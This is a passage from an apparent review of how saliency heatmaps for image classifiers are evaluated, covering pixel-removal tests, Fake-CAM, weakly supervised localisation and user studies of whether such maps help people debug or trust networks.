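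Gradient maps may also have done poorly partly because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are very similar, so removing scattered pixels loses little information. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread more widely over the image.

### What the shape of the hole reveals

Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn to recognise the class from the positions of the missing pixels. Similarly, a mask network can reveal the class to a classifier trained with it. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a task in which the class depends on whether an object is on the left or the right. A good heatmap marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained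 network is therefore right every time, and the test counts the heatmap as a failure.

They describe the effect with mutual information, *I*, which measures how much one quantity tells about another. Let *C* be the class, *M* the pattern of removed pixels and *x′* the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side is all the information about the class that a retrained network could use. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels add once the pattern is known, which is all the test is meant to measure. The second term is the information in the pattern itself. The last term can cancel the second, but it is zero if the network can work out the pattern from the altered image, for example when every missing pixel has the same colour.

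To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the patterns alone, without pixel values. On CIFAR-10, with patterns from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% on the full photographs.

Their method fills in the removed pixels so that the gap is hard to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If the four direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the four diagonal ones all 0.3, the pixel becomes 4 · 0.6/6 + 4 · 0.3/12 = 0.5. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, their equations depend on one another and must be solved together. The method then adds a little random noise so that the network can't recognise filled-in pixels by their exact averages.

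When the removed pixels are filled in this way, different versions of the test agree much more closely. Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods, four based on Integrated Gradients and four on guided backpropagation, and compared the rankings using a correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Versions compared | One fixed colour | Filled from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Hottest first or coolest first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
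| Hottest first or coolest first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With or without retraining, hottest first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, coolest first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

ROAD, short for "remove and debias", leaves out retraining because retraining now makes little difference to the ranking. Testing one method took 33 seconds instead of more than an hour.

The choice of filling also changed which method ranked best. With retraining and a fixed colour, Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad was the worst of the four variants when the hottest pixels were removed first and the best when the coolest were removed first. With the new filling it was the best in both orders, ahead of the squared and VarGrad versions that had done well in ROAR. The datasets differ, since CIFAR-10 images are tiny, but ROAR's ranking now looks much less secure. Rong and colleagues didn't include a random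 ranking among their eight methods, so their results don't show whether the plain methods beat chance.

Agreement between versions of a test supports their shared ranking but doesn't prove it right. Filling in removed pixels from their neighbours can also restore much of the information the tester meant to remove, especially when the missing pixels are scattered.

### A heatmap that explains nothing

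In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) built a heatmap called Fake-CAM to expose the weakness of average drop. It is 1 everywhere except in the top-left corner, where it is 0. It is the same for every photograph and class, and multiplying an image by it barely changes the image. The table gives results for VGG-16 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. ADCC is the combined score that Poppi and colleagues propose.

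| | Average drop (lower is better) | Increase in confidence (higher) | Deletion (lower) | Insertion (higher) | ADCC (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 11.12 | 19.56 | 53.52 |
| XGrad-CAM | 73.84 | 4.09 | 11.59 | 14.95 | 46.29 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 20.10 | 8.82 | 36.60 | 75.65 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 9.52 | 47.00 | 81.66 |
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 32.87 | 35.70 | 0.01 |

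Fake-CAM has the best scores in the first two columns by a wide margin. Its increase in confidence is close to 50% because this measure counts any rise in the score, however small, and a trivial change to an image raises the score about as often as it lowers it. Deletion detects the fake, but insertion on VGG-16 doesn't do so reliably, since Fake-CAM scores better there than both Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM.

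Genuine maps also score better when they are larger. On ResNet-50, the average drop was 33.0% for Grad-CAM and 12.8% for Grad-CAM++, but the Grad-CAM++ maps contained about twice as much heat. For one photograph of a plate of carbonara, four methods all had a drop of 0, so average drop does not show which is best, although the total heat in their maps ranged from 19% to 59% of the maximum.

ADCC combines average drop with two other quantities. Complexity is the total heat in the map. Coherency measures whether the map stays the same when the method runs again on the masked photograph. It is the correlation between the two maps, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The combined score is the harmonic mean

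$$\text{ADCC}=3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{complexity}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{average drop}}\right)^{-1}.$$

Grad-CAM's ADCC on VGG-16 is the harmonic mean of 0.692, 0.8435 and 0.3358, which is about 0.535. A harmonic mean is low if any of its parts is low, so Fake-CAM, with a complexity of 100%, scores almost zero. Score-CAM had the best ADCC on VGG-16 and three ResNets, while Grad-CAM had the best on two ResNeXts, a related design.

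Another fake map, a fixed central square covering a quarter of every photograph, could still do well on ADCC. It never changes, so its coherency is 1, and its complexity is 0.25. On VGG-16 it would beat Grad-CAM as long as its average drop stayed below about 69%, which seems achievable because ImageNet objects tend to be near the centre. ADCC also rewards small maps, which has little to do with faithfulness, since a network may use a large part of the image.

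### The replacement value can decide the result

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested how much the replacement value matters in breast MRI. Their model, a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network, classified scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They computed deletion scores on 116 test scans with four kinds of replacement. The first two, "black" and "white", were values far outside the range of any real scan. The third was the lowest value in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, makes the transformer skip a patch. A convolutional network has no direct equivalent, because its filters need a value at every position.

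| Deletion score (lower is better) | Black | Lowest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout, a method for transformers, scores slightly better than Grad-CAM with black patches and slightly worse with white ones. These differences are well within the margins of error, so they don't show which method is better. With black patches, every method scores about the same as a random ranking, and HiResCAM scores slightly worse. With attention masking, the same heatmaps score clearly better than random, so testing with black patches alone would have made all the methods look ineffective.

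HiResCAM does worse than Grad-CAM throughout. Its exactness in some convolutional networks doesn't extend to this transformer. The model was right for only 57% of the test scans, and Poolpol and colleagues say the ranking may not hold for stronger models. The low accuracy doesn't invalidate the test, because a heatmap should be faithful to a poor model too.

### Comparing class activation methods

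Dekdegue and colleagues compared Fusion-CAM, their combination of a Grad-CAM map and a Score-CAM map, with older methods on three convolutional networks. The table gives the average drop on 2,000 ImageNet photographs.

| | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26.32 | 16.88 | 47.98 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 23.60 | 21.10 | 47.03 |
| Score-CAM | 20.13 | 16.00 | 30.95 |
| Group-CAM | 19.29 | 16.23 | 46.02 |
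| Union-CAM | 16.34 | 15.03 | 30.64 |
| Fusion-CAM | 13.25 | 11.49 | 29.60 |

Fusion-CAM has the lowest average drop on all three networks, and it also did best on a second set of everyday photographs and four sets of plant leaves. But the method has a built-in advantage on this measure. It weights each map by multiplying the photograph by the map and checking the class score, which is nearly the same operation used to calculate average drop. Simply adding the Grad-CAM and Score-CAM maps together lowered the drop on ResNet-50 to 17.96%, less than for either map alone. This fits the pattern that maps with more heat have smaller drops, but Dekdegue and colleagues don't report how much of the image their maps cover.

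Deletion and insertion scores rank the methods less clearly. On the same ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, Fusion-CAM has the best insertion score, 67.12, but its deletion score of 19.26 is worse than Grad-CAM's 18.23 and Group-CAM's 17.86. Dekdegue and colleagues calculate an overall score by subtracting deletion from insertion, which gives 47.86 for Fusion-CAM and 47.62 for Group-CAM. Fusion-CAM takes about 4.2 seconds per image, compared with half a second for Group-CAM.

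Small differences in average drop may come from the experimental setup rather than the method. Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM produce the same map at the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, which is why Poppi and colleagues left XGrad-CAM out for those networks. Yet Dekdegue and colleagues report average drops on ResNet-50 of 26.32% for Grad-CAM and 22.53% for XGrad-CAM. They may have used another layer or a different implementation. Details of the setup can apparently shift the result by nearly four percentage points, which is more than the gap between Fusion-CAM and Union-CAM.

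The differences between studies are much larger still. For Grad-CAM on VGG-16 and ImageNet, the average drop is 66.42% in Poppi and colleagues' table and 16.88% in Dekdegue and colleagues'. The order also changes, with Grad-CAM++ doing far better than Grad-CAM in the first table and worse in the second. It would therefore be wrong to combine these class activation results with ROAR's results for the gradient and guided backpropagation in a single ranking.

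### Searching for a good score

A method can also optimise the score directly. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, divide the photograph into 64 regions. The basic search they build on tries every region, keeps the one that helps the class score most, and repeats this until all are ranked. This takes about 4,000 forward passes per image. Their method, TRACE, first looks for a good small set of regions by sampling many sets at random, keeping the best and sampling more like them.

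For a ResNet-101 on correctly classified ImageNet photographs, starting the search from TRACE's regions raised the insertion score from 0.841 to 0.848 but worsened the deletion score from 0.130 to 0.142. Gu and colleagues report that searches of this kind score far above gradient and random-masking methods on a larger model. They consider this a real advance because they use the insertion and deletion curves as their working test of faithfulness. However, a search that optimises a score should do well on it whether or not the score measures the right thing. It can also find combinations of regions that happen to activate the network on a mostly blank canvas, like the oval patch that resembles a balloon.

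### Do better networks have more faithful maps?

In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) trained VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny on each of three sets of 80 ImageNet classes. They saved each network at ten stages of training, with accuracies from about 10% to 80%, which gave 90 model states. For Grad-CAM, they measured how well the heat on a set of pixels correlates with the change in the prediction when those pixels are removed.

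This correlation showed no consistent trend with accuracy in any of the three architectures. Göller and colleagues report in their summary that explanations became more faithful as ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny improved, but that finding comes from other measures, which they applied only to CRAFT, a method that divides a network's activity into concepts. Grad-CAM's maps became more concentrated and more sensitive to small changes in the image as VGG-16 and ResNet-50 became more accurate. Users therefore can't assume that Grad-CAM will be more faithful on a more accurate network, and a more concentrated map late in training isn't evidence that it is.

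### What a good score supports

A good deletion score is evidence only that replacing the highlighted pixels with a particular filler lowers this network's score for the class faster than replacing other pixels would. Even this conclusion requires a comparison with a random ranking tested with the same filler, as the black patches in the MRI study show. If the result holds for several fillers, it is less likely to come from the strangeness of the altered images. A good average drop is weaker evidence unless the maps being compared have the same amount of heat.

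None of these scores shows that the unmarked pixels are unimportant. If a photograph contains two dogs and either alone is enough for the network to predict the class, a heatmap that marks only one can still get an excellent insertion score, although the network may have responded to both.

The published figures are also averages over hundreds or thousands of images. In Poppi and colleagues' study, Grad-CAM's average drop on VGG-16 was 66%, but the drop was 93% for one photograph of a tricycle and 54% for one of a white wolf. A doctor who relies on the heatmap for a particular scan would need to run the removal test on that scan.

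## What the maps are useful for

The tests so far check whether a heatmap reflects the network that produced it. Most people who draw heatmaps have a more practical aim, such as finding an object, finding a fault in a classifier or deciding whether to believe a prediction. A map can help with one of these aims but not another, so its usefulness for each aim needs separate evidence.

### Locating objects without box labels

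Drawing a box around every object in a large set of photographs takes much more work than naming the objects. In weakly supervised object localisation, a network trains on the names alone, and its heatmap is then used to place the box. A box usually counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. For example, two boxes of 100 × 100 pixels that are offset sideways by 30 pixels share 7,000 of the 13,000 pixels they cover, or 54%, so the box counts as correct. An offset of 40 pixels reduces the overlap to 6,000 of 14,000 pixels, or 43%, which is too low.

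Simonyan and colleagues used gradient maps in their entry to the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. A gradient map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object, so they used it as the starting point for GraphCut, a method that divides an image by colour. They estimated the object's colours from the top 5% of pixels in the saliency map and the background's from the bottom 30%. They then drew a box around the largest connected region that GraphCut assigned to the object. They did this for the five highest-scoring classes, and an image counted as an error if none of the five had both the right name and a correct box. Their error rate was 46.4% without training on boxes. The winner, which had trained on boxes, had an error rate of 29.9%, and their own entry from the year before, which had too, had 50.0%.

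Zhou and colleagues drew the box around the largest connected area brighter than 20% of the class activation map's maximum. The table gives their localisation errors on ImageNet's validation images, with one or five guesses per image.

| | CAM, one guess | Gradient, one guess | CAM, five guesses | Gradient, five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 56.4% | 61.3% | 43.0% | 50.6% |
| VGG | 57.2% | 61.1% | 45.1% | 51.5% |
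| AlexNet | 67.2% | 65.2% | 52.2% | 52.6% |

The CAM columns come from the altered networks and the gradient columns from the originals. AlexNet lost the most accuracy when Zhou and colleagues altered it, and a wrong label counts as an error even if the box is accurate. This is probably why the gradient did better than CAM on AlexNet with one guess.

The size of the map also matters. On GoogLeNet with its original 7 × 7 maps, CAM's error with five guesses was 49.3%, hardly better than the gradient's. Changing which boxes were submitted also lowered the error on the test images, from 42.9% to 37.1%, when the five guesses were a tight and a loose box for each of the top two classes and a loose box for the third.

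On an unaltered VGG-16, *Grad-CAM* reports an error of 56.5% with one guess and 46.4% with five. With one guess, the name and box were both right for 43.5% of images and the name was right for 69.6%, so the box was right for 62% of the correctly named images. The same calculation gives about 56% for the gradient and 64% for CAM on the altered VGG. Grad-CAM's small lead over CAM with one guess therefore comes from the better classifier, not from better boxes.

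This ranking does not hold in every study. In Dabkowski and Gal's comparison, which judged only the boxes, the gradient did better than class activation maps. The results may differ because researchers turn maps into boxes in different ways.

### Has localisation improved since 2015?

Class activation maps tend to mark a duck's head but not its body. Later methods encourage the network to use more of the object, for example by hiding random patches of the training images. Their published results suggested a large improvement, with the share of CUB bird photographs given both the right name and a correct bounding box rising from 49.4% to 62.3%.

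Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, traced much of this progress to how researchers had measured it. Many papers drew the box at a fixed brightness threshold, which favours maps that suit that threshold. Two methods spread the heat over more of a duck's body, but their boxes were hardly better than CAM's once each method used its own best threshold. Researchers had also used box labels, in differing amounts, to choose their settings, although the task is supposed to be done without them.

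Choe and colleagues gave every method the same small set of labelled images for choosing its settings, about ten per class for ImageNet and five for CUB. They used the best threshold for each method and counted only whether the box was right. The figures are averages over three networks.

| | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Class activation maps | 63.5% | 68.8% |
| Best of five later methods | 63.8% | 70.8% |
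| Network trained directly on the small labelled set | 66.3% | 92.0% |
| Fixed blob in the centre of the image | 52.5% | 59.7% |

The best later method on ImageNet was not the best on CUB, and with all the datasets combined, the largest gain over CAM was 0.2 percentage points. Anyone with a few bounding boxes per class would do better to train on them than to use them to adjust a heatmap method. The very high figure for CUB is a special case because every image contains a bird, so five images for each of 200 species give 1,000 examples of one kind of object.

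In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) found that results declined significantly without hand-drawn boxes, when they chose the model using only class labels and the threshold using only the image. They recovered most of the loss by using pseudo-boxes instead.

*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), an extended version of Choe and colleagues' study, also tests the methods that trace the class score back to the pixels. It uses photographs with outlined objects and scores each map by its average precision. Precision is the share of marked pixels that lie on the object, and the score averages this share as the threshold is lowered until the marked area covers the whole object. The gradient maps were heavily blurred first, which improved their scores.

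| | VGG | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation map | 59.2 | 63.6 | 58.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 58.6 | 57.3 | 56.7 |
| Gradient | 55.6 | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Guided backpropagation | 55.2 | 54.6 | 52.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 49.1 | 48.3 | 39.6 |
| Fixed blob in the centre | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.7 |

Class activation maps did best on every network, though only narrowly on VGG. This comparison of the two families for localisation is the cleanest, because all the methods were applied to the same trained networks, but it does not include DeconvNet. SmoothGrad's maps look tidier than raw gradients but did worse on all three networks, and did worse than the fixed blob on ResNet-50.

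### Why a good box is not an explanation

Choe and colleagues also show that a map can measure the evidence for a class perfectly and still locate the object poorly. Suppose a small patch showing a duck's head makes "duck" 95% likely, a patch of water 60% and a patch of feet 40%, because photographs of ducks usually show water and seldom show feet. A map with exactly these values is correct, but any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water, so no threshold outlines the duck. They prove that this happens whenever some part of the background is stronger evidence for the class than some part of the object.

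The suggested remedy is to add images of ducks with visible feet and of water without ducks to the training data. This changes what the network learns, which improves the map. Spreading the heatmap over the whole object, as F-CAM does, improves the bounding box but not the explanation. The fixed blob locates more than half of the objects in ImageNet without using a network.

### Finding faults in a classifier

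The best-known success comes from *Grad-CAM*, in which Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but classified only 82% of a separate test set correctly. Grad-CAM maps showed that it was relying on faces and hairstyles, and it was mistaking female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Selvaraju and colleagues added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of pictures the same and retrained the network. Accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%.

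The retraining is good evidence that the researchers had found a real fault. It is less clear how much the maps contributed, because a list of the misclassified pictures would have suggested the same explanation, and nobody tried to find the fault without the maps. The researchers also knew what a gender stereotype looks like, and a map of a hairstyle would mean much less to someone without that idea in mind.

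Controlled experiments start with a fault that the researchers have planted. For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues pasted all the birds in a training set onto sky and all the dogs onto a bamboo forest. The resulting network classified 97% of empty backgrounds as if the animals were there, so it had learned to rely on the backgrounds.

Heatmaps from gradients, guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and a dozen other methods all put importance on the background. Every method's heatmap had a similarity of between 0.78 and 0.98 to the expected map, where 1 means identical. But the expected map was partly built from the method's own heatmap for the empty background, which makes a high score easier to get. VarGrad scored highest, at 0.98, but scored only 0.075 when compared with a plain mask of the background.

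The same methods did not reveal mislabelled training images. Adebayo and colleagues swapped the labels of 10% of the images and compared the heatmaps for those images with ones from a network trained on the correct labels. The similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, so a user would have seen little sign of the error.

In one study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells a dog-breed classifier. They saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier. For a correctly trained classifier, the median rating was 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For a classifier that relied on the background of the photographs, the medians were 2, 2 and 3, in the same order, and some testers still recommended it. Testers rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of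 1, 2 and 1, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

### Faults that nobody suspects

The researchers in the bird and dog experiment knew to look at the background, but a hospital engineer who receives a trained network does not know which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this situation on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. For the hand X-rays, the task was to classify bone age, and they planted a clue in the images of one age group, either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

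They added each faulty network's clue to other images to check that the network used it. A network counted as faulty if the clue switched its answer to the planted class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time. The table gives the similarity between heatmaps for the hand X-rays with the tag as the clue.

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
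|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network, tagged image: match with the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, tagged image: match with the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Untagged image: faulty network against normal network | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps mark the tag when the network uses it (first row) and, somewhat less strongly, when the network ignores it (second row). A bright tag is therefore weak evidence of a fault, which agrees with the watermark experiments on cats and dogs. Guided backpropagation was the best of the four methods at marking the tag, but also the most likely to mark it when the network ignored it.

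The last row covers the case of an engineer who has only ordinary images without tags. With guided backpropagation, the faulty network's maps look much like the normal network's. The other three methods' maps differed between the two networks, which is more encouraging than the paper's conclusion suggests. But the engineer has no second network for comparison, and a map of an untagged hand can't point to a tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

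In a second study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, some participants learned in advance which false clues to expect. Participants rated classifiers on the same scale as before. Without a warning, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4 among people who saw only predictions and 3 among those who also saw SmoothGrad maps. So the maps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. With a warning, the SmoothGrad median was still 3. The only group to reject the classifier, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept named by the user affects the output.

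*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disagrees in part, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown false clues. Neither of the two studies by Adebayo and colleagues tested Grad-CAM, so their results don't settle how well class activation maps would do. The practical advice in the 2022 paper is to use a heatmap to check a suspicion. To do this, the user takes images that contain the suspected clue and draws the map for the class the clue is thought to favour.

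### Telling classes and networks apart

*Grad-CAM* includes two early studies of whether people can read the maps. In the first, 43 online workers saw heatmaps of photographs that contained two kinds of object, such as a person and a horse, and said which of the two each heatmap was for. The study used four methods to draw heatmaps for 90 image-class pairs, and nine people judged each heatmap.

| | Correct answers |
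|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 44.4% |
| DeconvNet | 53.3% |
| DeconvNet multiplied by Grad-CAM | 61.2% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 61.2% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so people learned almost nothing about the class from the two pixel-level methods. This matches the finding that the pictures from these methods barely depend on the class. DeconvNet did better than guided backpropagation, although its pictures are less attractive. Multiplying by the Grad-CAM map improved the results for both, but people still chose the wrong object in nearly 40% of cases.

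In the second study, 54 workers compared heatmaps from AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16, for images that both networks had classified correctly. The workers rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, with positive scores favouring VGG-16. The average score was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that the maps help people trust the better network. However, most of the effect was already present with guided backpropagation, which gives sharper pictures in networks with small filters. VGG-16 has much smaller first-layer filters than AlexNet, so the workers may have preferred the sharper pictures. A fairer test would use two networks with the same architecture but different accuracy.

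### Learning to predict the network

A stricter test of understanding is whether people can predict what a network will do with a new image. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran this test with 1,150 people and showed each person only one kind of heatmap. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the network's answers and heatmaps. They then predicted its answers for seven new images, shown without heatmaps so that the maps could not reveal the answers.

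There were three tasks. The first network had learned to distinguish wolves from huskies by the background, such as snow or grass. The second separated two families of plants by their leaves, which differ in details such as veins and edges rather than shape. The third often confused two species of fox. Half of the images in the wolf and fox tasks were ones the network got wrong, so people who relied on their own knowledge of animals would do badly.

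The usefulness score is the participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no heatmaps. In the first session on wolves and huskies, for example, accuracy was 77.6% with Grad-CAM and 55.7% without heatmaps, a ratio of 1.39. The table gives the overall scores for the three sessions.

| | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
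| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map that ignores the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM was clearly the most useful for the wolves and huskies, where a rough region is enough to show that the network is responding to the snow. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also gave statistically significant improvements there. For the leaves, only the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which can show single veins, gave significant improvements. Grad-CAM did only slightly worse, so the leaf results are weak evidence that fine maps are better for fine detail.

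The wolf experiment also partly counters the pessimistic results on unsuspected faults. Nobody told the participants about the background, and the maps helped them work out that the classifier was relying on snow. But snow was probably easier to notice than a tag that appears only on some X-rays, because it fills much of a photograph and was present in the examples they studied.

No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps show which regions the network uses but not which features it responds to there. If both species' maps mark the ears, a viewer still doesn't know whether the network is responding to their shape, size or colour. They found that maps were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike, which supports this explanation. With only three tasks, the evidence is only suggestive, and the foxes may also have been hard for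 other reasons.

The deletion score did not predict which maps would help people. If anything, methods with better deletion scores were slightly less useful. So even if we accept the deletion score as a measure of faithfulness, a good score is no substitute for testing the maps with users.

### Simpler aids

Many users only want to know whether to accept a prediction. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) studied this decision with 320 people and a ResNet-34. Everyone saw a photograph, the network's answer and its confidence, and decided whether the answer was right. Some also saw a heatmap, either from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the class score. Others also saw a map from a separate program that marks the most eye-catching object without using the classifier. Another group also saw the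 three training images from the predicted class that the network represented most similarly to the photograph.

| | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

These figures come from a deliberately difficult mix of images. The network had misclassified two-thirds of them, half of those because of tiny changes made to fool it. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM maps helped people almost no more than the confidence score alone, and a map that ignored the classifier did about as well as Grad-CAM. The similar images helped significantly more than Grad-CAM because they often made a mistake obvious. For example, when the network called a bee-eater a lorikeet, pictures of real lorikeets showed a different pattern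 of colours. A heatmap tends to mark the main object whether the answer is right or wrong.

The heatmaps appear more useful when the results are weighted to match the usual mix of easy and difficult photographs, leaving out the altered ones. On ImageNet, accepting every answer above a fixed confidence level was right 80.8% of the time. People with the confidence score reached 84.8%, and people who also had a heatmap reached up to 88.8%. On dog breeds, the fixed rule was right 81.1% of the time, and people with confidence scores or heatmaps did worse, at about 76%. Only people with the similar images did better than the rule, at 82.9%. Most participants knew little about dog breeds, and a heatmap over a dog's body doesn't help them identify the breed.

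Experts in machine learning showed the same pattern on ImageNet. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time and the six who used similar images 76.7%, though the groups were too small to support a firm conclusion.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether maps that locate objects well lead to better decisions. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations between users' accuracy and three localisation scores were between 0.15 and 0.22. In the other cases they were close to zero. Users often judged an answer correctly even when the map missed most of the object, presumably because they could see the object themselves.

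An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) studied this with nearly 1,000 people and four methods: Grad-CAM and BagNet, which produce heatmaps, and ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which match parts of the image to examples from training. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with its explanation but without the class name, and had to pick the correct one. They were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Since two of the methods don't rely on heatmaps alone, these figures describe visual explanations in general more than Grad-CAM in particular.

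Participants still liked having the explanations. They said a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate before they would prefer it.
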